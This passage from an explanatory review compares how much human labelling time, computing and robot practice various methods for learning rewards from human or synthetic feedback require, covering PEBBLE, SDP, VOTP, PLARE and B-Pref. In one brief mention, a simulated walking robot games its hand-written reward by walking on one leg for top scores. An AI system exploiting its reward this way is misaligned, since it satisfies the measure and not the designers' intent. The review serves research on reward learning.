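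| Minutes of attention | Time spent watching, answering and waiting | Demonstrations and preparation, if nobody adds them in |
| Environment steps | Actions the agent takes while practising | Whether a step is free, as in simulation, or wears out a robot |
| Computing cost | Processor time for training and for choosing or inventing labels | Whether a person has to wait for it |
| Final performance | How well the trained agent does the task | What it took to get there |

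Teaching can take much longer than the labelling itself. Ibarz and colleagues assumed that a person gives 750 labels an hour, or one every 4.8 seconds. At that rate, 48 labels would take less than 4 minutes. In *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muslimani and Taylor, 2025), people taught simple simulated robots with 40 or 48 comparisons per method, in sessions that lasted 60 to 90 minutes. Even if a session covered both of the methods the study tested, it took at least 37 seconds per comparison. Participants spent part of the session on instructions, example videos and a practice round, and probably spent much of the rest waiting for new clips.

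Methods that need the same number of labels can differ widely in computing time. Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared several methods using ten labels per task. On one set of recordings of a hopping robot, their method, VOTP, scored 91.1 and another method, Flow-to-Better, scored 90.5. On another set, VOTP scored 105.7 and Flow-to-Better scored 111.9. Flow-to-Better took about two days to train, while VOTP took less than two hours.

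Muslimani and Taylor's method starts with 50,000 steps of random movement. A simulator can produce these quickly, but a real robot that acts ten times a second would need about 83 minutes, with somebody nearby in case it hit something.

The size of a saving also depends on what the method is compared with. SPARQ used half as many queries as an agent that asked at every step, but no fewer than an agent that asked at random.

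### Exploring before the first question

An untrained robot mostly twitches. Clips of twitching look alike, so the teacher's first answers say little about the task. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, therefore let the agent explore before anyone judges it. For the first 10,000 steps, the agent earns a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations:

reward = ln(distance to the *k*-th nearest situation recorded so far)

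The table-clearing robot would get little reward for keeping its arm in a position it has often been in, and more for stretching towards the shelf or closing its gripper. By the time the teacher sees any clips, the robot makes a wider range of movements, including some worth preferring. Ibarz and colleagues solved the same problem with demonstrations, but those require a person who can do the task.

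### Updating old rewards

PEBBLE also makes more use of the agent's past experience by keeping old rollouts and recalculating all their rewards after each update to the reward model. Christiano and colleagues used algorithms that learn mostly from fresh rollouts, because the rewards attached to old ones go out of date whenever the reward model changes. This wastes a lot of the agent's experience.

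Suppose the reward model gave the table-clearing robot 6 for carrying six plates, and the teacher's next answers lower this to −3. PEBBLE changes the stored reward for every six-plate trip from 6 to −3. The robot can then learn from those trips to carry fewer plates, without having to drop more plates in the process. It improves faster between labelling sessions, so the teacher's next clips are likely to show better behaviour.

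Lee and colleagues tested this on three simulated walking and running tasks, with a synthetic teacher and ten training runs per method. With 1,400 labels, PEBBLE matched the same learning algorithm trained on the true reward. An updated version of the 2017 method, with up to 2,100 labels, didn't match its own algorithm trained on the true reward. Comparing each method with its own algorithm is fairer than comparing the two directly, because PEBBLE's algorithm is more efficient. On one task, the researchers also switched off parts of PEBBLE and found that recalculating old rewards improved performance significantly, and exploring first improved it further.

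Lee and colleagues then acted as the teachers themselves. They used 50 queries to teach a hopping robot to do a backflip and 200 to teach a four-legged robot to wave a front leg. A walking robot trained on the benchmark's hand-written reward had earned top scores by walking on one leg, and they used 200 queries to teach it to use both.

The later backflip needed 50 queries, compared with the 900 that Christiano and colleagues used in 2017. At 4.8 seconds each, 50 answers take 4 minutes. But the researchers report only that each experiment took at most an hour of human time. The 2017 backflip also took less than an hour, so the reported times don't show how much of the person's time was saved by asking fewer queries.

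### Softer labels and cautious estimates

With few labels, a reward model can become far too confident. The usual loss for a choice keeps falling as the predicted difference between the two clips grows, so training keeps pushing the difference up. Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning via Aligned Experience Estimation*, soften each label from (1, 0) to (1 − λ, λ). The loss is then lowest at a finite difference:

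R₁ − R₂ = ln((1 − λ) / λ)

With λ = 0.05, this is about 2.9. A larger difference raises the loss again.

Their second technique is a form of pessimism about actions the agent has never tried. It makes a separate, cautious estimate of value using only actions in the stored rollouts, and keeps the policy close to the one implied by that estimate. For problems with a finite number of situations and actions, Bai and colleagues prove that the cautious estimate never exceeds the true best value under the learned reward, and equals it once the rollouts cover every action in every situation. They report that the combination outperforms PEBBLE and several of its successors, most clearly when labels are scarce.

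Softening alone may contribute little. *B-Pref* tested it with a teacher that answered 10% of queries wrongly, and it helped only marginally. But that test dealt with wrong labels, whereas Bai and colleagues are mainly concerned with having too few labels.

### Bad recordings as free labels

Muslimani and Taylor's method, SDP (Sub-optimal Data Pre-training), starts training the reward model before the teacher gives any feedback. It records random movement and labels every step with the lowest possible reward, since nobody needs to watch random movement to know that it is bad. After the reward model has trained on these labels, the agent practises briefly with the same data, so that the teacher's first clips show something other than random movement.

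Some of these labels are wrong. In the running task, random steps had true rewards of at most 0.007, so a label of zero was almost exact. But in a task with a four-legged robot, some random steps had true rewards close to 1, and SDP still labelled them zero. SDP could do more damage in a task where random behaviour is often good, such as standing still without spilling a drink.

The researchers added SDP to four existing methods and tested them on nine tasks with synthetic teachers. SDP significantly improved learning speed or final performance in 23 of the 36 combinations of method and task, and significantly harmed neither in the rest. Recordings of a half-trained robot doing a related task worked about as well for SDP as recordings of random movement. For example, recordings of attempts at standing helped a robot learn to walk.

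Sixteen people then taught agents two simulated tasks. Seven used 40 comparisons to teach a pendulum to swing up and balance, and twelve used 48 comparisons to teach a cart to swing up and balance a pole (three people did both). Each person taught one agent with SDP and one with PEBBLE alone. On both tasks, SDP did significantly better in either learning speed or final performance.

Muslimani and Taylor found no significant difference between participants with different backgrounds, but the groups were too small to rule one out. On the pendulum, SDP's average final score was 642 for people with a computer science background and 328, with a margin of error of about 400, for the others.

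### Copying ten labels to thousands of pairs

With VOTP, the teacher compares ten pairs of clips, and the software labels thousands more pairs by their resemblance to those ten. A video model trained on clips of everyday human activity turns each clip into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar movements. The software then matches the labelled clips to the unlabelled ones using *optimal transport*, a method for moving quantities from one set of places to another with the least total effort. This is like giving each labelled clip an equal share of sand and spreading it so that every unlabelled clip also receives an equal share. Moving sand between dissimilar clips takes more effort, so most of it goes to clips that look alike.

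Suppose the teacher preferred clip A, in which the table-clearing robot holds a glass upright, to clip B, in which the glass tilts. The software has two new clips, C and D, to label.

| | Sand sent to C | Sand sent to D |
|---|---|---|
| From A | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| From B | 0.1 | 0.4 |

C looks like A, and D looks like B. The score for preferring C is

(0.4 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.6

on a scale from −1 to 1, so the software labels C as better. With ten labelled pairs, it combines the evidence from all of them and discards new pairs whose scores are too close to zero.

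For each task, Luu and colleagues copied ten original labels to 10,000 pairs for walking and hopping robots, or 50,000 for a simulated arm, then trained policies by offline reinforcement learning. The original labels were synthetic in all but one task.

| Labels | Walking and hopping (score) | Robot arm (success) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten labels only | 65.3 | 31.0% |
| Ten labels copied by VOTP | 92.8 | 67.6% |
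| Correct labels for all the pairs | 92.4 | 73.1% |

These gains are large, but the human time they save depends on the task. For walking and hopping, the same learner without copying needed about 50 to 100 labels to match training on the true reward. At 4.8 seconds a label, VOTP could save at most 7 minutes of judging. For the arm, the learner needed about 1,000 labels, so VOTP could save up to about 80 minutes.

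Copying may also spread a teacher's mistake on one of ten pairs to thousands of others. The video model may treat two clips as alike when they differ in the one detail the teacher cares about.

### A vision-language model as the judge

A vision-language model can replace all of the teacher's comparisons. In *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback Without Reward Modeling*, Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini a one-sentence description of the task and the first, middle and last frames of each of two clips. Gemini described and compared the clips, and a second query turned its reply into a label. Their method, PLARE, trains a policy directly on these labels, without a reward model.

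Gemini judged 10,000 pairs of clips in about 10 hours, or 3.6 seconds per pair, which is about as fast as a person would, but without taking up anyone's time. It got between 19% and 31% of its answers wrong, depending on the task, whereas the contractors in the Atari experiments got 5% to 10% wrong. Even so, PLARE, which trained on Gemini's answers, succeeded in 70.0% of attempts on average across four simulated arm tasks, compared with 78.3% for the same training with correct labels and 51.9% for imitating the recordings. Leaving out the pairs that Gemini judged equal improved the results on every task.

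These tasks suit a model that is given only three frames, because a drawer that starts closed and ends open looks much the same in those frames however long the clip is. But if the table-clearing robot bangs a glass against the tap and then puts it neatly in the rack, the three frames may not show the bang.

### Where a person is still needed

A person has to define what counts as good behaviour, which for PLARE took one sentence per task, such as "to open the safe door as large as possible". One sentence is enough for opening a door, but a backflip or a household's tastes would be harder to describe that briefly.

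Someone also has to supply the recordings. In a test on a real arm, VOTP used five human labels to learn to lift a banana and ten to learn to open a drawer. It succeeded in 8 out of 10 attempts at the first task and 7 out of 10 at the second, compared with 5 out of 10 at each without copied labels. The judging should have taken less than a minute per task, but a person had first operated the arm by keyboard for 50 attempts at each task, about half of them successful. If each attempt took 30 seconds, the recording took 25 minutes per task, which the label count doesn't include. PLARE's real-robot tests used 100 such recordings.

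These methods also have settings that depend on the task. VOTP discards copied labels below a certain score, and PLARE varies how strongly it guards against memorising wrong labels. Both research teams could compare settings by measuring success in a simulator. Without an automatic measure, a person would have to watch the trained robots to choose the settings.

### Ten minutes of live feedback

An experiment can also fix the teacher's time and measure what the agent learns. *GUIDE* (2024) did this with 50 adults who had no training in the tasks or the algorithms. Each gave live feedback for 10 minutes while an agent learned a bowling game, a treasure hunt or hide-and-seek. The agent then trained for another 10 minutes, and the researchers tested it every minute or two in conditions it hadn't encountered before.

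The baselines were two conventional reinforcement learning algorithms and a continuous-feedback version of Deep TAMER, a neural-network successor to TAMER. Deep TAMER received the same amount of human time as the method being tested, so a difference between them can't come from one teacher working longer. To test whether a person adds anything that a simple rule couldn't, the researchers also replaced the person in the treasure hunt and hide-and-seek with a hand-written reward. It rewarded the agent for exploring until the target came into view, and then for getting closer to it.

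A teacher giving ten minutes of live feedback has to pay attention for the full ten minutes. *CREW* (2024), a platform for research on people working with AI, used the same three games and told participants to click its positive and negative buttons constantly, for about 30 minutes in total. A teacher judging clips could answer about 125 queries in 10 minutes, and could choose when to answer them. Live feedback makes more sense when the agent learns quickly enough for the teacher to see the effect, as in these games.

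ICPL (In-Context Preference Learning) uses more computing to reduce the human attention needed. A language model writes several versions of the reward as computer code, and an agent trains on each one. A person compares videos of the trained agents, without having to read the code, and the language model uses the answers to rewrite it.

A few comparisons can change the whole reward in this way, but each round needs new training runs. If a round takes an hour of training and a minute of watching, five rounds take five minutes of someone's attention spread over five hours. Luu and colleagues, who developed PLARE, say that having a language model write reward code is impractical for real robots because it requires access to the simulator's code, and that testing the rewards usually takes several full training runs.

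### Synthetic teachers that make mistakes

*B-Pref* provides six synthetic teachers, each with at most one fault, so that researchers can see which faults a method tolerates.

| Synthetic teacher | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Perfect | Always picks the clip with the higher true return |
| Random on close pairs | Follows the Bradley–Terry model, so it errs most when returns are similar |
| Mistaken | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time |
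| Skipping | Refuses to answer if neither clip earns enough |
| Tie-giving | Answers "equal" if the returns are close |
| Short-sighted | Gives more weight to the end of the clip |

The short-sighted teacher multiplies each step's reward by 0.9 for every step that follows it in the clip. The last seven steps of a 50-step clip carry just over half the total weight. A plate dropped 40 steps before the end counts for about 1.5% as much as one dropped on the last step.

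The skipping and tie-giving teachers use a threshold equal to a tenth of the total reward the current policy gets, on average, over a clip of the same length. The skipping teacher's standard therefore rises as the agent improves, which imitates one of the habits MacGlashan and colleagues found in people.

PEBBLE and the updated 2017 method worked well with teachers that skipped queries or rated clips as equal. On the four-legged robot, these teachers produced better results than the perfect teacher. A perfect teacher has to choose even between two nearly identical clips, so the reward model may learn a distinction that doesn't matter. Both methods often did badly when the teacher gave wrong answers, either at random or on close pairs.

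*B-Pref* also tested when to collect labels. With a perfect teacher and the same total number of labels, PEBBLE performed similarly on most tasks whether it collected them evenly, mostly early or mostly late.

The number of labels varied greatly between tasks. *B-Pref* allowed PEBBLE between 500 and 2,000 labels for walking robots, but 10,000 or 20,000 for a robot arm pressing a button or sweeping an object into a hole. At 750 an hour, 20,000 labels would take a person almost 27 hours. In the experiment, a program supplied the labels instantly, so there was no pressure to use fewer.

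### How well synthetic teachers predict people

Results from synthetic teachers sometimes hold for human ones. In Muslimani and Taylor's cart-and-pole task, SDP performed about the same with human teachers as with a synthetic one. But the task had a clear goal and the instructions explained which clips were better, so participants had little reason to judge clips differently from the hidden reward.

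Tests with synthetic labels can also make a task look harder to teach than it is. Luu and colleagues used human labels to test VOTP on one set of hopping-robot recordings because labels from a program had failed with every method they compared, even in large quantities. Synthetic labels alone would have suggested that the task couldn't be taught from those recordings. The ant in the 2017 experiments also learned better from human labels than from synthetic ones.

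Other results were too optimistic, including those for several of the Atari games and for the random paths in the CRED study. A synthetic teacher never gets tired or misses something on the screen, and it judges clips only by the hidden reward. *B-Pref*'s faulty teachers make mistakes about that reward, but they don't judge by anything else.

Synthetic teachers are most useful for comparing algorithms that learn from the same kind of answer, because a person would have the same task with each algorithm. They are a poor guide to which questions people can answer, how long people take to answer them, or what people will want.

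Too few studies test their methods with outsiders. Muslimani and Taylor surveyed 45 studies of preference learning from 2012 to 2024, excluding work on language models and purely theoretical papers. They found that 22 had tested their methods on people other than the researchers, and only 41% of those had included non-experts. Researchers who teach their own agents know what the software can learn from, so the label counts they report may underestimate how many ordinary users would need.

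### Six kinds of feedback, 10,000 of each

For their 2025 comparison of six kinds of feedback, Metz and colleagues had a program produce the same number of labels of each kind. For each environment, the researchers recorded agents at different stages of training and cut the recordings into clips of up to 50 steps. They then created 10,000 labels of each kind:

- *Ratings* scored a clip from 1 to 10 according to its return.
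- *Comparisons* picked the better of two clips, leaving out pairs with very similar returns.
- *Demonstrations* showed an expert agent at work, and the reward model learned to rank these above random behaviour.
- *Corrections* showed an expert agent starting from the same situation as a clip and doing better.
- *Descriptions* gave the average reward for a group of similar situations and actions.
- *Descriptive preferences* said which of two such groups was better.

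The researchers fitted a reward model to each set, kept it fixed and trained agents on it. The two descriptive kinds of feedback generally worked best, although demonstrations worked better on a simulated swimmer. Some agents matched the expert in three environments. In others, including the swimmer and the ant, agents did much worse than those trained on the true reward.

The same number of labels can take more or less work, depending on the kind of label. Ten thousand comparisons would take a person about 13 hours at the usual rate. If a correction took 30 seconds, 10,000 of them would take 83 hours. Descriptions would be even harder to collect, because a person would have to assign an average reward to a group of situations that software had sorted by numerical similarity. The study shows how much a reward model can learn from each kind of label, but a designer choosing between them would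 also need to know how long each label takes.

Researchers often check a learned reward by measuring how closely it follows the true one, which takes much less computing than training an agent. Metz and colleagues found that this measure was only weakly related to the agent's performance. On the ant, the learned reward followed the true reward closely, but the agent did poorly. On a simulated humanoid, agents came close to the expert even though the learned reward was less accurate.

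Averaging the reward models for all six kinds of feedback matched the best single kind on a running robot, but did no better than the average single kind on a walking one. So asking the teacher for every kind isn't a reliable use of extra time.

### The main studies side by side

Human time includes waiting time where the study measured it. A dash means there is no figure for time, and "none" means a program did the judging.

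| Study | Teacher | Labels | Human time | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knox and Stone, 2009 (TAMER, Tetris) | 9 people | Live key presses | About 25 minutes expected, with practice | Other learning methods | 66 lines by the third game, against 5 for the fastest other learner |
| Judah and colleagues, 2010 | 10 people | Marks on recorded battles | 30 minutes, or 60 with agent practice | Practice alone | Critiques alone did better; nine of ten people reached a score of 50 |
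| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | People and a program | 700 per robot task, 5,500 per Atari game | 30 minutes to 5 hours | Training on the true reward | Nearly equal on robots, mixed on Atari |
| Ibarz and colleagues, 2018 | Mostly a program | Up to 6,800 per game | Up to 9.1 hours, estimated | Comparisons without demonstrations | Demonstrations typically halved the estimated time |
| Bıyık and colleagues, 2021 (DemPref) | 15 people | 1 demonstration and 15 comparisons | About 45 seconds' wait per query | 5 demonstrations | People rated the robot significantly better |
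| Lee and colleagues, 2021 (PEBBLE) | A program | 400 to 1,400 | None | Updated 2017 method with 1,400 to 2,100 labels | Matched training on the true reward with 1,400; the older method didn't |
| Interactive Agents Team, 2022 | People | 5.1 million marks | – | Imitation | 89% success, better than imitation |
| Rahtz and colleagues, 2022 | People | 700 sketches | About 10 hours | Random movement | Two apples eaten on average, against one |
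| Gajcin and colleagues, 2023 (ITERS) | A program | 3 to 123 marked stretches on average | None | Training on the complete reward | Equal on two tasks; matched its lane changes on the third |
| Yang, Jun and colleagues, 2024 | 10 people | 20 remarks | 11.3% less per answer | 20 comparisons | Ratings 23.9% higher |
| Muslimani and Taylor, 2025 (SDP) | 16 people | 40 or 48 per method | 60 to 90 minutes per session | PEBBLE | Faster learning or better final performance on both tasks |
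| Metz and colleagues, 2025 | A program | 10,000 of each kind | None | Comparisons | Other kinds matched or beat comparisons |
| Luu and colleagues, 2025 (PLARE) | A vision-language model | 10,000 per task | None for judging | Correct labels | 70% success, against 78% |
| Luu and colleagues, 2026 (VOTP) | Mostly a program | 10 per task | None in most tests | The same ten labels without copying | 68% success with the arm, against 31% |
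| Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026 (OPRIDE) | A program | 10 per task | None | Next best method | 65.3, against 57.0 |
| Tung and colleagues, 2026 (CRED) | 25 people | 6 per task | – | Random paths | Reward correlation of 0.78, against 0.57, on the delivery task |
| *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, 2026 (R4) | 8 people | 100 ratings per task | – | An earlier rating method | Return of 1,410, against 724, on the hopping robot |
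| Christie and colleagues, 2026 (MEMO) | 20 people | 224 comments | – | Two earlier methods | 78% success on new tasks, against 40% and 28% |
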